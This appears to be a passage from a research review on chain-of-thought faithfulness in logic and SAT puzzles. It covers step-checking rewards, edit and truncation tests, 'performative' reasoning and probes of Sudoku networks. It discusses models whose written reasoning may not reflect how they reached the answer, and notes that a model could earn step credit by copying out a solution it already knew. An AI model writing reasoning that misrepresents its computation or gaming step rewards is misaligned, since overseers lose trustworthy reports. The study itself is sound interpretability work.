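| Qwen3-4B | 67.3% → 73.7% | 76.6% → 88.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 49.0% → 55.7% | 81.4% → 89.3% |
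| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% → 77.9% | 77.1% → 93.1% |

The effect on contradictions is harder to interpret. In the grid puzzles that Qwen3-4B failed, its traces had 0.46 contradictions per 100 steps with the full reward. The rate was 6.77 when Ali and colleagues dropped the reward for novelty, but only 2.52 when they also dropped the penalty for contradictions. They suggest that a penalty without a positive reward gives the model too little guidance.

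Ali and colleagues don't report the rate for models trained only on answers, so the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is unknown. Failed traces were shorter with the full reward, at 9 steps instead of 49. They argue that length can't explain the difference because they counted contradictions per step. But a short trace should have fewer contradictions per step, because easy deductions tend to come first and later steps have more earlier claims to conflict with.

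Another weakness is that the solver checks the steps against the model's own translation of the clues, so it may accept a false deduction if the model mistranslates a clue. In 84 of Qwen3-4B's failures on 700 grid puzzles, the translated clues passed the solver's test but the answer was wrong.

The rewards also don't encourage written search. In the six-clause puzzle, DPLL could guess that b is false, but that step isn't valid here because the clauses don't imply it. The prompt for grid puzzles likewise requires every formal step to follow from the clues and earlier steps. The step "a is false" would pass even if the model hadn't written the branch that proves it. Since each grid puzzle has a single solution, a model could even receive credit for copying out a solution it already knew. Ali and colleagues find that 99% of the trained model's readable steps are valid. This shows that the model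 writes true statements about the puzzle as it has translated it, but not that it derives them in the order written.

### Feedback after every claim

A checker can also intervene while the model is still working. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku solves grid puzzles one claim at a time, such as "Alice owns the cat." A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person, rejects any claim that conflicts with the table, and fills in any entry with only one value left. In a second version, the program also gives a hint by naming an undecided entry with the fewest possible values.

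On 35 small puzzles from the ZebraLogic collection, Haiku solved 80% with the checks and 97% with checks and hints. Without either, it solved none when told to think step by step. That zero may well be a scoring error, because the smallest puzzles have only eight possible arrangements, and Ali and colleagues' smallest model solved 11% to 32% of a harder selection before any training. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their program for reading answers misread those of a second model, Claude Sonnet, and gave it zero in every baseline test.

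The program also accepts some claims it shouldn't, because it compares a new claim with the accepted ones but doesn't test whether the clues imply it. An invented claim therefore passes if it fits the table. In the version of the six-clause puzzle with (a∨b), this kind of check would accept "b is false" after "a is false", although the formula then has no solution.

Usmanova and colleagues tested the two kinds of help separately, running six puzzles three times each. Haiku solved 72% with the checks alone and 100% with the hints alone, and it made no contradictory claims in any run with hints. They conclude that its main difficulty was choosing what to work on next. A DPLL solver has to make that choice itself, so the hints replaced part of the search.

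The hints may have taken over more of the work than that. In the paper's sample run, two of the four hints list only one possible value, giving away the answer. One lists the cat as Alice's only possible pet before Haiku has made any claim about pets. As described, the program uses only the accepted claims and the rule that no two people share a value. Those aren't enough to produce this hint, so the program must also have had access to a clue or the solution.

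*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model write freely. At intervals, a copy of the model reads the text so far and lists the current state of the solution, while the original keeps writing. If a checking program finds a violation, the system deletes everything the original has written since the copy was made and inserts a description of the error. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning training from 69.8% to 90.6%, with only 3% more tokens.

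The copy of the model made mistakes in 0.04% of the states it read from maze solutions. A position in a maze is much easier to read off than the premises of a deduction, which helps explain the contrast with the 75.5% that Berdoz and colleagues found. The copy also has the same input as the original model, so it might supply a state that isn't in the text.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed when reading errors do harm. In their mathematical model, each step of a trace is either compliant or in violation, and feedback changes the chance of moving between these states. If feedback repairs real violations at least as often as the model does unaided, missed violations only leave some errors in place. False alarms are worse because they can push a compliant trace into violation. A system that mistakes the assumption "Try a true" for an assertion would raise a false alarm and interrupt a legitimate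 branch.

### Valid steps and the source of the answer

If every step in a trace follows from its stated reasons and every branch ends in a contradiction, the trace proves that the puzzle has no solution. This holds however the model produced the trace, even if its answer was fixed before it wrote the first step. A user deciding whether to believe "no solution" therefore needs only a strict check of the steps.

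None of these systems carries out that check. Sourav and Balwani graded verdicts on unsolvable formulas but not the arguments behind them, and the puzzles in the other experiments all have solutions. Comparing the gaps in a search tree with the verdict that follows it, as proposed earlier, would need an extractor that follows branches more reliably than GPT-5-mini recovered premises in Tents.

Checking the steps doesn't show whether the answer came from them. Usmanova and colleagues give an example in which the reasoning correctly establishes that Adam is the engineer and Chris the teacher. Every deduction would pass a step check, but the final answer swaps the two jobs. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze model similarly wrote a legal search and then a different path.

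Such mismatches between the text and the answer are informative. When the two agree, though, checking the text doesn't reveal whether the model worked out the answer from its steps or settled on it first. The feedback experiments show that models respond to corrections, but each correction adds outside information, so the improvement doesn't show how much the model relied on its own earlier lines.

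## Editing the reasoning or cutting it short

An experimenter can test whether a model's later output depends causally on its written steps by changing those steps and keeping the puzzle the same. They stop the model partway, alter a line and let it continue as though it had written that line itself. Much of this work follows *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes.

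The four common tests are easiest to see on the six-clause puzzle, where the reasoning begins "Try a true. Then b and c are true, so d is true, and clause 4 fails. So a is false."

- Truncation: delete everything after some point and see what the model does without it.
- Forced answer: cut the text and add words such as "The answer is", so that the model has to answer at once. Otherwise it could just write the missing steps again.
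- Inserted error: make a correct line wrong, for instance by changing "a is false" to "a is true".
- Replacement with a known target: substitute a step that leads to a particular different answer, as in the earlier idea of inserting "guess b true" after "a is false".

Some researchers count how often the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step, forces an answer, and calls the step "decorative" if it has hardly any effect on the result. Others measure the model's confidence. *LIFT* (2025) scores step i by

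$$\log p(a\mid q,r)-\log p(a\mid q,r^{(i)}),$$

where q is the question, r the original reasoning, r⁽ⁱ⁾ the same reasoning with step i altered, and a the original answer. If the alteration lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is about 0.41, even though the model would still most likely give the same answer.

### Changing "a is false" to "a is true"

Suppose the experimenter makes this change just after the retraction. A model that works strictly from the altered line would reach the same contradiction again. Because the text now presents "a is true" as a deduction, the model would have no guess to take back and would declare the puzzle unsolvable. A model that ignores the line would continue to treat a as false and give the usual solution. A model that notices the problem might write "wait, a true has already failed", restore "a is false" and also give the usual solution.

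Ignoring the edit and repairing it therefore produce the same answer, but a model can repair the edit only if it has read the text. *RFEval* (2026) tries to separate these cases by planting wrong reasoning in a model's input. It classes a response as faithful if the model follows the error to a wrong answer or openly corrects it, and as unfaithful if the model silently corrects it. But a model that silently corrects the error may still have used the text. It may have detected the conflict in a single pass without writing anything about it, and it can still use the failed branch under "a true".

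Long reasoning also tends to repeat itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering or removing one step while leaving the others in place rarely had a meaningful effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning as a whole.

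A changed answer can also be misleading. A strange line may confuse the model, and if the only possible verdicts are "solvable" and "unsolvable", a confused model will often give the predicted one by chance. Inserting "guess b true" avoids most of this problem because the guess is legal, so the model has nothing to repair, and the predicted answer is a complete assignment. The experimenter still has to check how often the model gives that assignment without the edit, because it is one of the puzzle's two solutions.

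### Planted errors and natural ones

How readily a model corrects an error edited into its reasoning depends on the kind of error. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on solutions to 4×4 Sudoku and multiplication problems. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. To test the models, the researchers cut a solution just after its first error and had the model continue from there.

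On Sudoku, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the errors written by another copy of the model that had learned from clean solutions. In multiplication, the planted errors included almost every mistake the models really made, so a lack of variety in the planted errors doesn't explain why the models failed to transfer what they had learned.

This matters for edit tests because the experimenter's errors are also planted. A model might correct nearly all of them, and so appear not to rely on its written reasoning, but still carry its own mistakes into its answers. Wu and colleagues had trained their model to catch planted errors, so the gap may be smaller in other models. They also checked only whether the model recognised the error in the next step and corrected it in the one after, not whether its final answer depended on the error.

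### Edits with a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used chains of facts rather than logic puzzles. The model gets a list of facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", and has to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each name it reaches. The experimenters then replace one of these names with another whose own chain is also in the list, so that continuing from the new name leads to a different, known answer.

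Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer after 88.2% of the 873 edits. Each edited step contradicted a fact in the prompt, so the model could have corrected it, but it rarely did.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tested the same steps by activation patching. They left the written name alone and replaced the network's internal vectors at that position with vectors from a run in which the name was different. When they replaced the vectors at layer 8 of 36, the model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same vectors at a random position. By layer 20 the effect had disappeared, presumably because later tokens had already picked up the name from lower layers.

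For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 67.6% for text edits and 54.8% for patching. Its patching rate fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its steps. A model could normally get its answer in another way and follow the text only when the two conflict. In line with this, the gap for the larger model was widest on two-step chains (20 points), which are the easiest to follow without writing anything, and narrowest on six-step chains (7 points).

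But some of the gap may come from patches that didn't fully work. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat as the upper limit, produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. A patch at layer 8 also leaves the original name in the layers below. Editing the text tests more directly whether changing the written steps changes the answer in the way they imply, and on these chains the larger model gave the implied answer nearly nine times out of ten.

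Following a chain of facts resembles unit propagation, but the model never has to guess or backtrack. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would follow an edit to its written reasoning when that reasoning is a search.

### Leaving out the wrong answers

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly and in the right format. That left 224 of 250 runs for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, explain how such a filter can distort the result. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer changes appropriately after the edit. The filtered rate then exceeds the rate for all runs by

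$$\Delta=\frac{E[AC]}{E[C]}-E[A]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

For example, suppose a model solves 60 of 100 puzzles, and it responds appropriately to edits in 48 of the 60 it solved but only 16 of the 40 it got wrong. The filtered rate, which counts only the solved puzzles, is 80%, while the true rate across all 100 is 64%. Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 points on 1,000 arithmetic tasks with the language model GLM-5.3.

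The filter would matter more for hard logic puzzles, where wrong answers are common. It would exclude DeepSeek R1's failed search on the ten-variable formula, although a wrong answer that follows from a bad deduction is good evidence that the model used the reasoning it wrote.

### Corrupting one step and deleting the rest

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined an inserted error with truncation. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured how far the correct answer was still ahead of its closest rival. A network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Ye and colleagues take the best correct token's logit minus the best incorrect token's logit and divide by a constant that makes different models comparable. If LD is this lead, their measure is

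$$\mathrm{NLDD}=100\times\frac{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

When the correct answer starts out ahead, a value of 100 means that its lead has vanished, and a negative value means that the lead has grown. Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 problems from each of three collections:

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Rule chains (PrOntoQA) | Bracket matching (Dyck-n) |
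| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 | 12.5 |

PrOntoQA is the closest to a logic puzzle. It gives rules such as "all zumpus are impus" and asks whether something follows about a particular individual. Solving it takes a chain of deductions but no search. All three models got at least 99% of these questions right, but the same kind of damage removed most of DeepSeek's lead and a fifth of Llama's, and increased Gemma's. A model's accuracy therefore did not indicate how much it depended on its text.

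Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's result as a sign that its reasoning is made up after the fact and distracts from an answer the network has already computed. But they compare a complete, correct chain with one that is both corrupted and shorter, so Gemma might be more confident because there is less text between the question and the answer. Cutting a correct chain at the same point would separate the effect of the error from that of the deletion. Gemma's score for bracket matching is hard to interpret because Gemma solved none of those problems, and Ye and colleagues say they kept only problems that were answered correctly.

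The "decay" in the title refers to the finding that corruption does the most damage 70–85% of the way through the reasoning, after which further steps contribute little. But in the detailed results, only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak in that range. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the peak is at the last of the 16 steps, so there is no later decay to observe. An error in the last line may do so much damage because that line often comes close to stating the answer. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a small effect could mean the preceding steps were already sufficient.

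### When the answer comes before the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B answer at many points during their reasoning. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each model's final answer from its internal activations. For comparison, another language model read the text so far and reported whether it indicated an answer. The study used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), but no logic puzzles.

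On MMLU-Redux, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, well before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

They summarised the mismatch as the difference between how fast the forced answers improved and how fast the text reader improved. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it. For R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was much smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.334 and 0.185.

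Models can answer many MMLU questions from memory, but they cannot do this with a newly generated SAT formula. A network might still solve a formula with five variables in one pass, so correct early answers would be unsurprising at that size. If a model forced to answer at the start of its reasoning were already correct on formulas with 50 variables near the threshold, that would be strong evidence that the written search was unnecessary.

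If a model is cut off partway through its reasoning and made to answer, a correct answer is less informative, because the text before the cut may have already solved much of the puzzle. In the six-clause puzzle, "So a is false" rules out half of the assignments, and the rest is easy. The text may even contain the answer already. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checks for this on maths problems by measuring how often the correct answer appears before the cut.

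Boppana and colleagues also examined backtracking. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer from beginning to end. In these responses, 20 of every 1,000 steps were backtracks, reconsiderations or sudden realisations, compared with 45 in the others. For backtracks alone, the rates were 1 and 3 per 1,000. Boppana and colleagues infer that these steps reflect real uncertainty, and write in their abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. "Almost exclusively" is too strong, because the steps were almost half as frequent in the steadily confident responses as in the others.

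A harder question could also produce both more uncertainty and more backtracking, even if neither caused the other. If the text recorded a search, the predicted answer should often change around a retraction. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent relationship of this kind. The change in confidence tended to come before the written reconsideration in some combinations of model and question set, and after it in others. The results also depended on how many steps they allowed between the two.

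### Steps after the answer seems settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the written reasoning of nine open models with their internal state at each step. They used the logit lens, which turns a layer's internal vector into probabilities for the next token, and counted a model as committed to the correct answer when that answer's probability exceeded 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the correct answer when it appeared anywhere in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over seven sets of problems. On one of these sets, Logical Deduction, which contains small ordering puzzles, agreement averaged about 72% across the nine models.

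The text measure is crude for this purpose because someone searching for a solution may mention the correct answer as one possibility long before settling on it. Li and colleagues would count that mention as reaching the answer.

In 58% of the mismatches, the model kept writing while the internal measure hardly changed. Li and colleagues tested whether these steps mattered by cutting the text at one of them and asking for an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. They take this as evidence that the steps were not needed. But from these steps they had chosen the one where the correct answer was most probable, so part of the advantage over a random cut comes from that choice.

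Their other test is more convincing because it leaves the rest of the reasoning in place. They replaced one step with equally long text from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when the replaced step was apparently settled, which is within chance variation, and by about 2 points when it was a nearby or random step. Even replacing a random step did little damage, as one would expect if the reasoning is redundant or the answer appears elsewhere in it.

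The two sets of problems most like logic puzzles gave opposite results. On Logical Deduction, cutting the reasoning at a settled step gave accuracy 8.0 points higher than cutting it nearby. On PrOntoQA it gave accuracy 4.5 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Replacing a settled step on PrOntoQA lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. So when deductions depend on earlier ones, a step can matter even if the internal measure suggests that the answer is settled.

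### Evidence that models use the text

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that the reasoning text affected the probability of the final answer in nearly all their models. They trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using either worked solutions or rewards for correct answers. As they restored more of a model's reasoning, the probability of its final answer generally rose towards its level with the full text, except in one group of Gemma models.

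They also gave each model reasoning of similar length that it had written for a different question. This swap took place after training, unlike the swaps in the maze experiments. The original answer became less probable in every run they report. The average drop in its probability ranged from 0.05 for one Gemma model to 0.92 for one Qwen model, and was at least 0.84 in every Qwen run.

If the tokens had only provided time for computation, reasoning about another problem should have worked about as well. The models must therefore have used some of the content, but they may have used only the last line. A maths solution usually ends by calculating the answer, so one swapped in from another problem ends with the wrong number. Editing an intermediate result and leaving the final calculation for the model to write would be a better test of whether the model works through the steps.

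These results are compatible with the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. R1 could recall many of the facts it needed, while the small models had to calculate. Neither experiment used logic puzzles.

### The missing experiment on search

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have edited a general language model's own reasoning on SAT, grid or knights-and-knaves puzzles to test whether the edits change its answer. Wu and colleagues came close with Sudokus, but every move fills a cell that has only one possible digit, so the model never has to guess. Phua and colleagues changed their models' choices by inserting text into SAT records, but those models were small transformers trained only on solver runs. Sourav and Balwani's proof-search prompt changes the instructions, and the model then writes new reasoning. Pan and Pan built tasks with circuits of logical gates, but they edited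 the problem rather than the model's text, and working out a circuit's output from known inputs takes no search.

The experiment could be run on any open model that writes out its reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1. SAT formulas suit it unusually well, because a solver can compute what should follow from any edit. The experimenter could choose formulas with several solutions, reverse one of the model's legal guesses and check whether the final assignment agrees with the new guess. Using formulas too large to solve in a single forward pass would make it harder for the model to find the answer without relying on its written reasoning.

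Some edits should not change the answer. In the failed branch of the six-clause puzzle, the experimenter could replace "d is true, and clause 4 fails" with "d is false, and clause 3 fails". Both versions are legal and refute "a true". A model that follows the search should reach the same solution after this edit and a different one after the edit "guess b true". A model that merely reacts to unfamiliar text might change its answer in both cases.

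For an unsolvable puzzle, the experimenter could delete the refutation of one branch from the model's reasoning. If the answer depends on the search, a model that is free to continue should return to that branch and refute it before answering "no solution". If the model answers immediately, it may have refuted the branch internally or may never have needed the refutation, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

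## What the network computes without writing it down

If a model has refuted a branch without writing the refutation, the evidence must be in the vectors inside the network. Researchers study these vectors mainly with probes and activation patching. Logic puzzles suit both methods because a solver can compute what the network ought to represent at each step.

A probe takes the vector x from one layer at one token and estimates the probability that some fact holds:

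$$P(\text{fact})=\sigma(w\cdot x+k).$$

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant k to labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new puzzles, the vector contains the information in an accessible form.

The network may still not use that information, or may not even have computed it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that has just written "guess a" has already derived b. If every formula in the probe's training set contains clause 1, (¬a∨b), then b is true whenever a is, and a probe that detects only "a is true" will look like a detector for b, even if the network has not derived b. A network may also compute a fact that its later layers ignore.

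Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used activation patching, which replaces a network's internal vectors, on chains of facts. The method tests whether the network uses a fact. If one direction in the vector represents "b is true", reversing the vector along that direction should make the network continue as if b were false. A mere change in the output is weaker evidence because any large disturbance can cause one, so random changes of the same size are a useful control.

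### Candidate digits in a Sudoku network

People who solve Sudokus often note the candidates for each empty cell, the digits they haven't yet excluded. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), Shah, Dikkala and colleagues tested whether a network tracks candidates too. They used the Sudoku model mentioned earlier, which learned only from puzzles that can be solved with seven human strategies and no guessing. The training text listed the digits in the order a solver had placed them and did not include candidates.

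At various stages of a puzzle, Shah and colleagues named an empty cell and looked at the network's scores for the nine digits. If the solver had three candidates for that cell, they took the network's three highest-scoring digits and counted how many matched. The average overlap rose from 93% with 35 filled cells to 99% with 75. Three digits picked at random would match one of the solver's three candidates on average.

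The abstract describes this as linear probing, but Shah and colleagues trained no probe for it. They named a cell and then read the network's output, so the network may have computed the candidates only after the cell was named. The result shows that the network can produce the candidates, but not that it had already stored them for every cell. Near the end of a puzzle, most cells have only one candidate, so the 99% mainly shows that the network can find the right digit. The test also covered only puzzles that the network solved.

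In their training experiments, the network did much better when it learned to write down easy digits first. A version that learned to fill the cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2% of the puzzles, while one that learned the solver's order solved 87.2%. This second version got 94.2% of the cells right when it chose which cell to fill next, and 99.0% when the solver chose. Finding a cell that was ready to be filled was therefore harder than filling it, and the text shows only the result of that choice.

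### Rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, did train probes. Their network has the same design, but its training runs include guesses and failed branches, and it solved 97.5% of 150,000 new Sudokus. They probed the vectors at the marker that follows the printed digits, before the network had written anything:

| What the probes had to report | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
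| --- | --- | --- |
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Is this digit a candidate for this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Does this row, column or box contain this digit? | 243 | 100% |

The network evidently tracks which digits each row, column and box contains, rather than the digit in each cell. An empty cell's candidates can be worked out from this record, because they are the digits that its row, column and box all lack. But the record doesn't determine the digit in a filled cell, since a 7 can appear in a cell's row, column and box without being in the cell itself.

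The angles between the probes' directions support this reading. Suppose the direction for "7 is a candidate here" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. The cosine between the directions for two cells should then be 1/3 if the cells share one of these, 2/3 if they share two, and 0 if they share none. In one middle layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and 0. The candidate probes therefore seem to add up facts about rows, columns and boxes, which a probe can do even if the network hasn't stored the result separately.

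To test whether the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 grids where it was about to place a particular digit. They changed its vectors along three probe directions so that the row, column and box seemed to already contain the digit. The score for that placement, 16.8 on average, fell by up to 25 points, and the network's first choice changed in at least 95% of cases at every layer. At the layer where the score fell most, 73% of the new choices were legal on the real grid.

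The changed choices alone are weak evidence, because they were almost as common at the earliest layers, where Kniazev and Fijalkow say the record of rows, columns and boxes hasn't formed yet. The drop in score is better evidence, because it was only 9 to 15 points at those layers but 19 to 25 points at later ones. A comparison with random directions would have made the test stronger.

The evidence is more convincing for the simplest forced move, filling a cell that has one candidate left. The last layer contains 91 neurons that respond to this situation, each for one cell, and together they cover all 81 cells. When one of them activates, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell. The earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first among the nine in 98.8% of cases, so the boost selects the right move.

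Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 grids with two such cells. When they disabled the neuron for the cell the network was about to fill, the probability of that move fell by 0.59, while the score of the other forced move rose slightly. The second cell acts as a control, since general damage to the network should have affected both moves.

This is close to an internal match for one kind of written step, filling in a digit that the rules force, because the network has a mechanism that detects when a digit is forced. The detection happens for all cells at once, as in the network that Pan and colleagues built by hand, while the text contains one move at a time. But filling such a cell is only unit propagation. Kniazev and Fijalkow didn't analyse how the network picks a guess, recognises a dead end or restores the grid after a failed branch, which are the steps that distinguish search from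 plain deduction.

### Merging paths instead of following them

A network can also solve a search problem internally by a method quite unlike backtracking. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) describes small transformers that receive a list of arrows between points, along with a start and a goal, and have to name the next point on a path to the goal. An arrow A→B works like the two-literal clause "if A, then B", so finding a path from A to F is the same as proving F from A.

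Suppose two chains start at the same point, A→B→C→D→E→F and A→P→Q→R→S→T, and their ten arrows are listed in random order. The goal is F, so the right answer is B, but the two arrows from A don't show whether B or P leads to F. A search that follows one branch at a time might try P first, go through Q, R and S to the dead end at T, then return to A and follow the other chain.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that their networks instead keep a set of reachable points for every point in the graph and enlarge all the sets in parallel. In each layer, a point's vector takes in the set of another point at the edge of its own set. In the ideal case, the sets grow like this:

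| Point | From the arrows | After one merge | After two merges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | C | C, D | C, D, E, F |
| C | D | D, E | D, E, F |
| D | E | E, F | E, F |
| P | Q | Q, R | Q, R, S, T |
| R | S | S, T | S, T |

B already reaches D and D already reaches F, so the second merge adds F to the set for B. The set for P doesn't contain F, so the network can answer "B" without trying P or backtracking. Each merge can double the distance covered, so $k$ merges can cover up to $2^k$ arrows that would otherwise have to be followed one at a time.

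To find this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights, marked the ones that affected the output, and traced which parts of the input each of them depended on. They then looked for an unbroken series of merges connecting every point on the correct path to the answer. They found one for almost all inputs in the networks that had learned the task well, but not in an untrained network. However, they discarded operations that didn't fit the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that the networks may also use other methods. Many merges also combined smaller sets even though larger ones were available.

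The difference between merging and backtracking matters when reading a chain of thought, because a network that found "B" by merging could still write "Try P. Then Q, R, S and T, a dead end. Go back and try B." Every line would be legal, but the network would have ruled out P before it wrote the first word.

Path merging can't replace search on SAT puzzles, though. It works for clauses 1 and 2 of the six-clause puzzle, which lead from a to b and from a to c. But clause 3 forces d to be true only when b and c are both true, so d isn't in the set for either one, and joining paths end to end won't find it. So path merging isn't enough even for unit propagation, and guessing adds alternatives that can't all be true together.

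### Larger graphs

Training on ordinary random graphs failed because the goal in such graphs is usually one or two steps away, so the networks saw few long paths. When the path lengths were balanced, a six-layer network became nearly perfect on graphs with up to 41 points. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, using 236 million examples each time. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell towards zero. On graphs with up to 31 points, making the networks larger had no clear effect on how much training they needed to learn the task.

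They also trained networks to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back. Three layers were enough at all the sizes tested, which fits the theory that written steps reduce the work in each pass. The task still became harder to learn on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

Saparov and colleagues infer that greater scale won't produce robust search under standard training. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from tiny networks trained only on graphs, and they concede that much larger models might behave differently. The experiments do show that a suitable parallel algorithm can exist, and that training can produce it at one size but fail to do so at a slightly larger one.

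### Solving without words

Some models do extra computation between question and answer without producing text. Coconut is a method that trains a model to feed the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Its developers suggested that these vectors could represent several paths at once, as in a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one step at a time.

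In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this on two sets of logic questions that require following chains of categories. On ProsQA, the set with more misleading paths, a small Coconut model answered 98% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% for a model that had learned to answer immediately. But removing the extra vectors hardly ever changed the Coconut model's answers. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models to answer both with and without the vectors, Coconut's advantage disappeared. The gain had come from better training data, not from a search in the extra vectors. The model may still search while it processes the question, as the path-merging networks of Saparov and colleagues do.

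The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) improves its answers by repeating its computation. It is a 27-million-parameter network with two internal states, one updated more often than the other. It runs the same layers on these states up to 16 times and turns the result into a complete grid. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied it on very hard Sudokus. Its grids came steadily closer to the solution over the 16 rounds, while an ordinary transformer that answered in one pass still had more than 30 cells wrong. A network that repeated its layers on a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, so the two-state design doesn't explain the improvement.

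In Sudoku, the slower state seems to contain a draft of the solution. Freezing it after the first round lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, while freezing it halfway through had little effect. Copying a later version into an earlier round slightly improved the result, and copying an earlier version into a later round made it worse.

Rodrigues and Kang describe this as refining a solution step by step. It resembles repairing a complete proposal more than it resembles DPLL, which extends a partial assignment and backtracks to a recorded guess. A procedure that only improves proposals can find solutions but can't prove that none exist. However, the smooth improvement is an average over many puzzles, so there could still be abrupt revisions in individual ones.

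Probes can also read information from HRM's states that the network has not been shown to use. They predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell's digit broke a row, column or box rule. When Rodrigues and Kang removed the probe directions from the states, performance changed no more than when they removed random directions, although one would expect a network that repairs its drafts to use this information. The 88% is hard to judge without knowing how many cells broke a rule, since a probe that always predicted "no violation" might do nearly as well.

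The network could still depend on rule violations if it represents them in several places, because removing one direction would leave the other copies intact. Rodrigues and Kang also broke the states down into thousands of learned features. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered the share of correct cells by 3.6 points, about the same as switching off 50 random ones (3.4 points). They conclude that the computation is spread across the whole state. We therefore shouldn't expect every network that solves Sudokus to have a neat circuit like the one Kniazev and Fijalkow found.

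### Moving the reasoning into a direct answer

Patching can test what information written reasoning leaves in a pretrained language model's hidden states. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) asked two models each question twice, once telling them to reason step by step and once telling them to give only the answer. They then copied the vector at each token of the reasoning into the last position of the answer-only prompt. The 25 tasks included small ordering puzzles and Web of Lies, a set of questions about people who either lie or tell the truth.

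Most of these transplants failed. On average, 17% of the vectors led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer and 28% led Qwen 2.5 7B to it, well below the models' accuracy when they answered directly without any patch. Mehrafarin and Konstas then averaged the successful vectors for each question, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the vector in the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction:

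| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Answer only, with a direction for each question | 85% | 86% |
| Answer only, with one average direction per task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, a model wrote 19 tokens on average, compared with about 200 to 250 when it reasoned step by step. It may look as if the models could have solved the questions while writing almost nothing, and the written reasoning got in the way.

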